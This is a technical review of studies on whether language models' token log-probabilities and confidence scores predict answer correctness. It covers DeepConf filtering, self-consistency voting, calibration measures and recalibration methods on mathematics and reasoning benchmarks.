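With the base version of Qwen3-8B and one of the power-sampling methods, log-probability correlated almost perfectly with correctness on MATH500. The correlation was weaker but positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and negative on IFEval. This pattern depended on the benchmark and the type of model, but hardly on the decoding method.

On IFEval, the base models' likelier replies broke the instructions more often, while post-trained models showed small positive correlations between a reply's likelihood and whether it followed the instructions. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base model may have seen few examples of instruction-following during training, or may not distinguish likely text that follows the instructions from likely text that doesn't. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test either.

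Post-trained models also had mostly positive correlations on the other benchmarks, while base models' correlations varied more. This surprised Zenn and Geiping, because researchers usually consider base models better calibrated. The results don't contradict that view, because these correlations reflect discrimination, not calibration.

Normalizing sequence likelihood by length did not significantly change the rank correlations at this level, so length alone doesn't explain why likelihood separated the questions.

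The near-perfect correlation for MATH500 can overstate how well log-probability predicts whether an individual answer is correct. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten bins of equal size, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the bins' average log-probabilities and their accuracies. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers. Suppose accuracy rises from 46% in the lowest bin to 64% in the highest, two points at a time, and the bins' average log-probabilities are evenly spaced. The ten points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1. But even in the top bin 36% of the answers are wrong, and the AUROC for individual answers is only about 0.57.

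Spearman's coefficient, which compares the ranks of individual answers, is about 0.11 in this example. It cannot reach 1 because correctness has only two values, and its ceiling is about 0.87 when half the answers are right. The ceiling of 0.71 that Zenn and Geiping give is for a related measure, Kendall's tau-b. They plotted their own Spearman coefficients without listing the values. The plot shows the same pattern across models and benchmarks as the Pearson plot, but with less extreme values. "Near-perfect" therefore describes the trend across groups of answers and does not mean that a prediction about one answer is reliable.

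Likelihood also predicted correctness better where models were more accurate. For every combination of model, benchmark and decoding method, Zenn and Geiping compared accuracy with the correlation between likelihood and correctness. These two quantities had a correlation of r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained models. However, the data points are not fully independent, because they cluster by benchmark and there are only six benchmarks. If the link holds more widely, likelihood is less reliable on tasks where the model is often wrong, which is where users most need a warning.

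It also matters for training a model on its own likeliest answers, since this would reinforce any that are wrong. When Zenn and Geiping tried this with Qwen3 base models, it often helped on MATH500 but had mixed results elsewhere.

### How difficulty alone can produce the result

Likelihood can distinguish questions a model is more likely to answer correctly from those it is less likely to, even when it gives no information about which answer to a particular question is right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each.

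| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a right answer to the easy question has a higher score than a wrong answer to the hard one. Another 18 pairs are ties, which count half, and in the remaining pair the wrong answer has the higher score. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.9. But within each question all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score doesn't help choose an answer.

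The pooled AUROC can be high even when wrong answers score higher than right ones within each question. Suppose the easy question's right answers score 0.80 and its wrong answer 0.85, while the hard question's right answer scores 0.30 and its wrong answers 0.35. Picking the highest-scoring answer to either question then always gives a wrong answer. The pooled AUROC is still 0.81, because the right answer scores higher in the same 81 pairs.

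In general, the pooled value is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

Here N_same is the number of right–wrong pairs that share a question, A_same is the fraction of them in which the right answer scores higher, and N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. Pairs from different questions vastly outnumber the others in any sizeable test, and they made up 99.05% of the total on average in experiments by Zhou and colleagues. For one confidence score, A_same was 0.583, A_diff was 0.801, and the pooled AUROC was 0.799. A reader who saw only the pooled AUROC would greatly overestimate how well the score picks the right answer from several attempts at one question.

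Confidence seems to carry information about a problem's difficulty apart from whether the answer is correct. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) considers only mathematics problems that a model had solved correctly. Among these, the problems that other models solved less often tended to have longer solutions and less stable answers. The average rank correlation between difficulty and an answer's tendency to change under perturbation was 0.49.

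The comparison across questions is still useful. Answers to hard questions are more likely to be wrong, so a signal of difficulty is a good reason to send a reply to an expert, though not a reason to prefer one reply to the same question over another.

### Thirty-two answers to the same question

To remove the effect of difficulty, Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and calculated a separate rank correlation for each question. The coefficients were spread symmetrically around zero for both base and post-trained Qwen3 models. The average was positive only on MATH500.

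With 32 answers, chance alone typically produces coefficients of about 0.18 in either direction (1/√31), so a single negative value is weak evidence and the average is more informative. The low temperature may also have weakened the relation, because it keeps the model close to its most probable answers and makes their likelihoods vary less.

Questions with more right answers among the 32 tended to have more positive correlations, though the spread was wide. An example suggests why. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each. Likelihood ranks the right answer above every wrong one if it is the 0.7 answer, but below the most common mistake if it is one of the others. Across a set of questions that includes both cases, the average correlation can be close to zero even though likelihood is strongly related to correctness on each question, because the positive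 and negative correlations cancel. The user cannot tell which case applies without knowing the right answer.

The result has a direct consequence for self-consistency, which samples several answers to a question and takes the most common final answer. For ordinary low-temperature samples, Zenn and Geiping found that weighting each vote by the probability of the text that produced it often lowered accuracy compared with equal votes. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li and colleagues (2026), including Zenn and Geiping, likewise found equal weights the most robust choice for their own search method.

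Weighting votes by probability counts the same information twice, because sampling already gives likely answers more votes. It also penalizes answers that the model can express in many ways. Suppose the right answer has six wordings with a probability of 0.1 each, and a wrong answer has a single wording with a probability of 0.4. In 100 samples, the right answer gets about 60 votes and the wrong one about 40. Weighting each vote by the probability of its wording makes the totals about 60 × 0.1 = 6 and 40 × 0.4 = 16, so the wrong answer wins.

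### *Deep Think with Confidence*

Fu and colleagues, from Meta and the University of California, San Diego, also started from majority voting, but they used a different score and much longer answers. Their method, DeepConf, is for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before the final answer. At each position, it takes the k most probable candidates for the next token and averages their log-probabilities, with the sign reversed:

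C = −(1/k) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

The value is higher when the distribution is more peaked. With k = 4, four candidates at 0.25 each give 1.39, while candidates at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.46. The increase comes mainly from the three less likely candidates, whose log-probabilities become very negative. If the top candidate stays at 0.97 and the others change to 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the value rises again, to 5.49.

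Fu and colleagues set k to 20. Averages over an attempt mostly fell between about 10 and 22 in the mathematics competition they plotted, so the score is not a probability and has no calibration to test. The method uses it for ranking and for weighting votes. They compared several ways of turning the scores of single tokens into one score for an attempt:

- The mean over the whole attempt, also known as self-certainty.
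- The lowest group score. A window of 2,048 tokens slides along the attempt, and the least confident window supplies the score.
- The bottom-10% score, which averages the least confident tenth of those windows.
- The tail score, which averages only the last 2,048 tokens.

Local scores can reveal a breakdown that is hard to see in the overall mean. If an attempt of 20,480 tokens has a confidence of 17 except for one stretch of 2,048 tokens at 12, its overall mean is 16.5, but its lowest group score is 12. Fu and colleagues observed that such drops often occur with words like "wait" and "think again".

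They tested five models on four mathematics competitions and the science questions of GPQA. For each problem they generated 4,096 attempts, then repeatedly drew 512 of them and chose a final answer, either by majority vote or with the help of the confidence scores. In the filtered versions, only the most confident 10% of the attempts could vote. These are the averages over 23 combinations of model and benchmark:

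| How the final answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.0% |
| All attempts, weighted by the overall mean | 83.0% |
| Top 10% by the first tenth of the attempt | 81.9% |
| Top 10% by the overall mean | 83.9% |
| Top 10% by the lowest group score | 84.4% |
| Top 10% by the last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

Weighting votes without filtering gave no improvement on average, probably because right and wrong attempts have similar scores. If right attempts average 18 and wrong ones 16, each right vote counts only 12.5% more than a wrong one. With two candidate answers, this changes the outcome only when the right one has between about 47% and 50% of the votes.

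Filtering did better, and some gains were large. With the tail score, DeepSeek-8B rose from 69.6% to 83.9% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament problems (HMMT25). In the best-known result, GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.9% with filtering on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, compared with 97.0% for majority voting and 91.8% for a single attempt. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the improvement over majority voting is about one problem.

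Filtering also made some results worse. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B dropped from 82.6% to 75.7% when filtering used the tail score, and to 74.0% when it used the overall mean. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 80.3% on HMMT25 with the overall mean. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models being overconfident on problems they get wrong. Keeping the top 90% of responses was safer but raised average accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

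DeepConf can also reduce computation by stopping attempts early. For each question, it first runs 16 complete attempts and uses their lowest group scores to set a threshold. It then stops any later attempt when the score for its current window falls below that threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. The strict version, which sets the threshold by the top 10% of those scores, generated 44% to 85% fewer tokens on the mathematics benchmarks. The largest reduction was for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

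Only part of these savings comes from confidence, because the 95% rule stops sampling once the attempts agree. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, abandoning unconfident attempts saved 30% of the tokens, and adding the 95% rule raised the saving to 67%. For DeepSeek-8B on the same problems, the savings were 57% and 78%.

### How large the disagreement is

The gap between the two studies is smaller than one would infer from the 99.9% figure. The average gain from the tail filter was 1.5 percentage points, and most of it came from one model.

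| Model (number of benchmarks) | Majority vote | Top 10% by tail score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B (5) | 80.9% | 86.4% | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (5) | 73.5% | 74.7% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (5) | 78.8% | 79.2% | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (4) | 92.3% | 91.4% | −0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (4) | 93.3% | 93.9% | +0.6 |

Without DeepSeek-8B, the average gain is about 0.4 points. DeepSeek-8B is Qwen3-8B trained further on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The two models have the same size and design but gained very different amounts, so the score's usefulness seems to depend on how a model is trained.

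Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a separate group, got more even results in *Believe Your Model* when they reran this kind of voting with 128 attempts per question and let only the more confident half vote. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with a majority vote to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and from 73.9% to 75.2% for Qwen3-32B. Their averages count every question equally, so GPQA, with 198 of the 318 questions, dominates them. As in the earlier tests, weighting all the votes without filtering added only about 0.2 points for each model.

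Yang and colleagues also tried taking the answer of the single most confident attempt. This was hardly better than a majority vote on average (73.4% and 73.9%), and on one competition it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 93.3% to 87.1%. The confidence scores of right and wrong attempts overlap considerably, so one confident attempt can easily be wrong. Filtering works better because it only has to make the right answer a little more common among the attempts counted in the vote.

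Voting accuracy is an indirect test of a score. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five attempts, four with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer. If the right attempt scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1, the score ranks the attempts perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. A comparison with Zenn and Geiping needs a direct measure of how well the score ranks attempts at one question.

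### Testing the explanations

Zhou and colleagues supplied such a measure. They tested five reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Zenn and Geiping had used two of these models, either without long reasoning or in smaller sizes from the same family. Zhou and colleagues calculated four scores from the same attempts, each averaged over all the tokens. Self-certainty is DeepConf's overall mean. The logit gap is the difference between the log-probabilities of the first and twentieth candidates. Negative entropy is token entropy with its sign reversed, calculated from 20 candidates. The top log-probability is the log-probability of the most likely candidate at each position.

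| Score | Same question (AUROC) | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Top log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The right-hand column gives the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher share of right answers also has the higher average score. In both columns, guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranked questions better than they ranked answers to the same question in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and score, which agrees with Zenn and Geiping.

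Part of that advantage comes from questions that a model always or never answers correctly, which affect only the comparison across questions. When Zhou and colleagues excluded them, the logit gap's value across questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The remaining difference between the values across and within questions was not statistically significant for the logit gap or self-certainty, but it was for the other two scores.

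**The choice of score** explains much of the disagreement. The top log-probability is close to what Zenn and Geiping measured, since a model at low temperature nearly always writes its likeliest token. When half the answers are right, its AUROC of 0.528 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from zero, while self-certainty's 0.615 corresponds to about 0.20. The gap was larger for Qwen3-8B, where the top log-probability had an AUROC of 0.493 and self-certainty had 0.672. Both scores were computed on the same long attempts, so neither trace length nor the choice of questions can explain the gap.

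For Qwen models, the useful information thus seems to be how far the unlikely candidates score below the likely ones, which the log-probability of the written token mostly leaves out. Another advantage of the logit gap over entropy is that changing the temperature cannot reorder the attempts, because it multiplies every gap by the same factor.

Scoring **local windows** instead of the whole trace matters less. In tests by Fu and colleagues, replacing the overall mean with the lowest group or tail score raised the filtered average from 83.9% to 84.4% or 84.5%, so the overall mean accounted for more than half of the gain. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that early tokens were close to useless for choosing between attempts at one question, and that short windows at the end did better than windows of the same length at the start. But even the tokens of the final answer, the best segment on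 average, reached an AUROC of only 0.633. Average confidence over a whole reasoning trace also depends on the kind of text it contains, since digits and punctuation have higher confidence than words.

Learned methods may make better use of each token's position. According to *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a network trained on the sequence of confidence values separated right and wrong attempts more clearly than the raw values did. The most predictive position also varies by task. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had a model argue about the strengths and weaknesses of student essays and another model grade the arguments. Confidence in the first few tokens was often the best predictor of the grade, which measures argument quality, not whether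 an answer is correct.

The effect of **trace length** is harder to assess. Zenn and Geiping limited attempts to 3,072 tokens to reduce cost, which is 1.5 times the length of DeepConf's window. In Fu and colleagues' AIME 2025 tests, attempts averaged about 16,000 tokens for Qwen3-32B and 26,000 for DeepSeek-8B. Zenn and Geiping also tried Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on, but many attempts reached the limit before giving an answer and accuracy often declined, so that trial cannot show whether likelihood works better in long attempts.

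Li and colleagues tested DeepConf and self-certainty on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model that writes short solutions. With eight answers to each school mathematics problem in GSM8K, an ordinary vote at a temperature of 1 was right 31.6% of the time, self-certainty 32.2% and DeepConf 33.4%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the ordinary vote to 41.3%. The small gains from the confidence scores fit the idea that these scores need long attempts, but they could also be small because the model is tiny or because it is usually wrong.

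**The model and the task** affect how well these scores predict correctness. Within questions, GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC between 0.508 and 0.529 for all four scores, which is close to guessing. It was also the only model whose average dropped with DeepConf's tail filter. Gemma 4 E4B had an AUROC between 0.655 and 0.667 for all of Zhou and colleagues' scores, so even the top log-probability was informative for that model. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) reports an even wider range when comparing attempts over whole benchmarks. Confidence clearly separated right from wrong attempts for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, but hardly did so for Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA. For Qwen2.5-Math on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, wrong attempts had higher average confidence than right ones.

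Anyone who wants to filter attempts by confidence should therefore first test the score on labeled questions from a similar task, using several attempts at each question from the same model. An AUROC computed from one answer per question can't replace this test, because it includes no comparisons between answers to the same question.

### Using each comparison for a different decision

Zhou and colleagues turned their findings into a procedure that uses the model's confidence to set the number of attempts at each question. It relies on the first 1,000 tokens of each attempt, which contain a fair amount of information about how hard the question is. The program keeps sampling until 32 attempts have an early logit gap above a threshold, or until it has made 256 attempts, so harder questions get more attempts. The researchers set the threshold for each model on separate data.

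The program then ranks the attempts from least to most confident, using the logit gap over their last 500 tokens, and weights each vote by its rank. The first attempt in the ranking counts once and the thirtieth counts 30 times. This avoids the nearly equal weights that made DeepConf's unfiltered vote so similar to a majority vote.

Compared with a majority vote over 256 attempts, the procedure used 82.4% fewer tokens and raised average accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. Using confidence to choose the number of attempts produced the whole saving but lowered average accuracy to 78.44%. Using it to weight the votes as well then added 1.1 points. Weighting improved accuracy for four of the five models. The fifth, Gemma 4 26B, scored 90.86% with weighted votes and 90.87% with equal votes.

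## Which tokens to count: a 2026 study of mathematics answers

A solution to a mathematics problem usually contains working followed by a final number. A confidence score can count every token of the solution or only the tokens of that number. Zhou and colleagues compared these choices by how well they ranked attempts at the same problem. Ma and colleagues asked which choice gives a score that can be read as the probability that the answer is correct.

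Ma and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, two Qwen3 models and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 300 from SVAMP and 400 from GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Each prompt contained one solved example and told the model to write its final number after four hash signs, where a program looked for it. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had learned another format, which they think is the main reason for its low accuracy. Some of its correct answers were therefore probably marked wrong because they didn't follow the hash signs.

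### Four averages from one response

Ma and colleagues averaged the token probabilities over the whole response or over the final number, using either the arithmetic or the geometric mean. The geometric mean (the length-normalized probability) is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and a single unlikely token lowers it far more. For example, an answer with nine tokens at probability 1 and one at 0.01 has a geometric mean of 0.63 and an arithmetic mean of 0.90.

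They compared these averages with P(True) and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model several times with random parts of it switched off. These are the ECE values for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Score | GSM8K (82.4% right) | SVAMP (82.7% right) | GSMHard (35.0% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response, arithmetic mean | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.457 |
| Whole response, geometric mean | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.320 |
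| Final number, arithmetic mean | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Final number, geometric mean | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.615 |
| P(True) | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.333 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.149 | 0.095 | 0.152 |

The whole-response arithmetic mean had a lower ECE than either final-number score in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The geometric mean did so in all but two, both on SVAMP, although Ma and colleagues say it did so in all 15. It was practically tied with the final-number scores for Llama-3.1-8B and slightly worse for Qwen3-8B (0.033 against 0.028).

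### Why the final number is almost certain

ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it equals that gap when every bin is overconfident. On GSMHard, Llama-3.1-8B's final numbers had an accuracy of 0.350 and an ECE of 0.622, so their average probability was about 0.97. The ECE of Qwen3-8B's final-number scores was 0.042 on GSM8K, 0.190 on GSMHard and 0.028 on SVAMP. These values equal its error rates, as they would if every answer had a score of 1.

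The scores saturate because the model computes the probability of the final number after writing the working. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates the uncertainty about an answer given only the question from the uncertainty that remains after a particular chain of reasoning. The two are related by

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

where the sum runs over every chain of reasoning the model might write. Suppose a model's working leads to 102 in six attempts out of ten and to 112 in the other four, and it then copies the result with a probability of 0.99. Given the question alone, 102 has a probability of about 0.6. But the logprobs of any single response show 0.99, whichever number it ends with.

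Nakkiran and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from their theory of why base models are calibrated. The theory requires that a model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. In mathematics it usually can't, because it has to work through the problem to find the answer.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call the effect "implicit answer conditioning". They gave models that read images the same questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one example, the model had to read a length of 2 inches and answered 3 both times. Its confidence in that answer rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it, and ended higher than without reasoning. Across their benchmarks, reasoning usually raised accuracy but made the probabilities of the answer tokens worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The ranking worsened more in a model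 trained to reason than in one only prompted to. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length was not the cause.

Images add a source of error that text questions don't have, because a model's reasoning can settle while the picture remains unclear. Text-only models also settle on an answer early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) collected trial answers from five reasoning models at intermediate steps, and between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the final one. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence computed from token logprobs was above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and that its calibration got worse as the reasoning went on.

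### Are whole-response averages well calibrated?

Ma and colleagues conclude that averaging over the whole response gives calibrated confidence by adding up small but consistent differences in probability. An expected calibration error of 0.053 on GSM8K seems to support this, but the error is 0.457 on GSMHard with the same model and score.

The average confidence behind these figures explains the difference. If the scores are overconfident in every bin, adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the average confidence. For the whole-response arithmetic mean, this calculation gives nearly the same value on all three benchmarks:

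| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K / SVAMP / GSMHard | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.775 / 0.820 / 0.258 | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.650 / 0.728 / 0.320 | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.938 / 0.943 / 0.701 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.97 |

Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower on GSMHard than on GSM8K, but its average confidence hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's figures fit the same pattern, with an average confidence of at most 0.81 on GSMHard and between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K. Each model seems to have a typical token probability, and the score looks well calibrated on benchmarks where accuracy happens to be close to that probability.

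This also offers a simpler explanation for why the geometric mean had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean for all five models on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues suggest that occasional unlikely steps are useful evidence of a wrong answer. That may be true, but the geometric mean is also always the lower of the two, and lowering an overconfident score improves its calibration. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and SVAMP, where the arithmetic mean was already close to the accuracy, the geometric mean made calibration worse.

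### Do the averages rank answers?

A score can rank individual answers even if its average stays constant. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities through its GSM8K responses. The curves for right and wrong answers overlapped at first, then tended to rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones. Ma and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would show how much the two groups' scores overlap.

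Their Brier scores give an indirect test. Giving every answer a score equal to the model's accuracy yields a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K is 0.824 × 0.176 = 0.145. Any score with a lower Brier score than this must contain information about individual answers. The whole-response means were lower, at 0.131 (arithmetic) and 0.138 (geometric), while the final-number score was higher, at 0.167.

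On GSMHard, the constant would get a Brier score of 0.228. Every average did much worse, mostly because its scores were too high overall. Subtracting a uniform excess d from every score lowers the Brier score by d². If the excess equals the ECE, the Brier score falls from 0.416 to 0.207 for the whole-response arithmetic mean, from 0.299 to 0.197 for the whole-response geometric mean, and from 0.606 to 0.219 for the final-number arithmetic mean. All three are then below 0.228, so all contain some information about correctness, and the whole-response scores seem to contain a little more.

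Direct measurements suggest that this information is modest and shrinks on harder problems. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, ranked answers by the average logprob of the whole response, which gives the same order as the geometric mean. These are AUROC values, with DeepScaleR the hardest of the three benchmarks:

| Model and score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average logprob | 0.722 | 0.554 | 0.528 |
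| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepConf | 0.833 | 0.719 | 0.731 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, P(True) | 0.419 | 0.334 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average logprob | 0.754 | 0.622 | 0.602 |

The average logprob of Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than guessing on the two harder benchmarks. DeepConf's use of the less likely candidate tokens helped here too. P(True) was worse than guessing on all three benchmarks, so wrong solutions usually scored higher than correct ones. Using a different prompt, Ma and colleagues measured a fairly low ECE of 0.097 for the same model's P(True) on GSM8K, but they did not measure how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

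Outside mathematics, the average logprob could also rank answers backwards. On three kinds of logic puzzle, Zhang and colleagues found AUROC values of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.46 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The evidence doesn't all favor counting every token. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, located the exact answer within each response and compared its average token probability with that of the whole response. On mathematics problems, the results depended on the type of model:

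| Model | Whole response (AUROC) | Exact answer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The post-trained models' results don't contradict those on saturation, because saturated scores can still rank answers correctly. Orgad and colleagues also used prompts with little or no instruction, so their models may have written less working before the answer. By contrast, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that tokens late in the response were the most useful for training a model to lower the entropy of its own output, but that the final answer's tokens were not enough by themselves.

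A whole-response average of token confidence may largely reflect the response's length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 solutions to each of 300 GSM8K problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. When comparing solutions to the same problem, DeepConf's overall mean had an AUROC of 0.595, while preferring the shorter solution had an AUROC of 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the confidence score that length could predict, the rest was about as good as guessing. Averaging over tokens doesn't itself make the score depend on length, but wrong solutions tend to be longer and can contain more hesitant text. The study tested only one small model, so comparing a whole-response average with a plain token count on new data would help show whether the average is useful there.

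### Monte Carlo dropout

Ma and colleagues kept each response fixed, ran the model over it several times with random parts switched off, and recorded the probability distribution at each token of the final number. They then measured how much the runs disagreed:

disagreement = entropy of the average distribution − average entropy of the separate distributions

If one run gives "7" a probability of 1 and another gives "9" a probability of 1, each distribution has an entropy of 0. Their average gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is 0.69. The confidence score is 1 minus the disagreement (or 0 if that is negative), so it is 0.31 here. If both runs split their probability evenly between "7" and "9", the disagreement is 0 and the confidence is 1, because the score doesn't count uncertainty that all the runs share.

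Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for every model, with values from 0.028 to 0.188. But the comparison favors it, because Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate for each model and benchmark using 100 labeled questions, while the other scores were not tuned this way. The rate largely determines how high the confidence scores are. In the tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising it from 0.10 to 0.20 increased the ECE from 0.159 to 0.576.

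Monte Carlo dropout also had a worse Brier score than a constant confidence score equal to the model's accuracy for four of the five models on GSMHard. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, dropout scored 0.252 and the constant scored 0.228, where lower is better. Dropout's low ECE on GSMHard seems to come mostly from an average score close to the model's accuracy. The method also needs about five extra runs and access to the model's internals, so someone who receives only logprobs cannot use it.

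### Asking for P(True) in place

To avoid the extra computation of a separate P(True) prompt, Ma and colleagues tried adding the True/False question to the end of the original response. If the program has kept the model's computations for the earlier text, the model only has to process the added question. This cut the number of tokens processed for the check by 88% on average, and by 79% to 93% in individual tests.

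The version that takes less compute was calibrated at least as well as the standard method in 10 of the 15 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the ECE fell from 0.097 to 0.030. But calibration was much worse for the two Llama models on GSMHard, the benchmark where they made the most mistakes. The ECE there rose from 0.333 to 0.465 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.251 to 0.481 for Llama-3.2-3B.

### Correcting the scores with labeled answers

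Ma and colleagues tried three ways of correcting the scores with labeled answers.

The study applied temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a fitted T, to the final-number scores. Every fitted T was above 1 (from 1.67 to 4.48), as expected for overconfident scores. On GSMHard, a T of 2.37 reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's final-number arithmetic mean from 0.622 to 0.091.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b. Ma and colleagues applied it to P(True):

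corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

Here s is the difference between the logits for "True" and "False", or equivalently ln(P(True) / (1 − P(True))). For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the fit gave a = 0.57 and b = −1.74. An answer with a P(True) of 0.90 is corrected in three steps:

1. Convert the score: s = ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20.
2. Apply the fitted numbers: 0.57 × 2.20 − 1.74 = −0.49.
3. Convert back: 1 / (1 + exp(0.49)) = 0.38.

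In the same way, 0.99 becomes 0.71 and 0.50 becomes 0.15. The correction reduced the ECE from 0.333 to 0.087. It cannot change the AUROC, because a positive a keeps the answers in the same order.

In some cases, the fitted values of a and b also show that P(True) had little useful signal to correct. For DeepSeek-R1-8B on SVAMP, a was 0.022 and b was 0.83, so the correction turned a P(True) of 0.50 into 0.70 and 0.99 into 0.72. The ECE fell 95%, from 0.241 to 0.013, but nearly every answer now had about the same score. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, a was negative, so the correction reversed the order of the answers, yet the ECE still fell from 0.058 to 0.032.

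Isotonic regression finds the steps that best match the labeled answers, rather than fitting a formula. A higher raw score can never get a lower corrected score. Suppose answers with scores of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 are wrong, right, wrong and right, with wrong counted as 0 and right as 1. The right answer at 0.95 scored below the wrong one at 0.97, so the method gives both the average, 0.5. The corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

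This flexibility often produced the largest improvements. For Llama-3.1-8B's final-number arithmetic mean on GSMHard, the ECE fell to 0.064, compared with 0.091 for temperature scaling. But a score that is already well calibrated can get worse. For Llama-3.2-3B's P(True) on GSM8K, the ECE rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

For Llama-3.1-8B, 50 labeled examples were enough for a substantial improvement on all three benchmarks, though GSM8K and SVAMP needed more for a stable result. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the number of wrong answers in the sample. At this model's accuracy, 50 random GSM8K answers include about 9 wrong ones, while 50 from GSMHard include about 32. They suggest deliberately sampling more wrong answers. The fit would then have to weight those answers less to avoid overestimating the error rate.

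### Moving a correction to other questions or models

Ma and colleagues also fitted corrections on one benchmark or model and applied them unchanged to another. These are the results of isotonic regression for the final-number arithmetic mean, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B:

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 |
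| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 |

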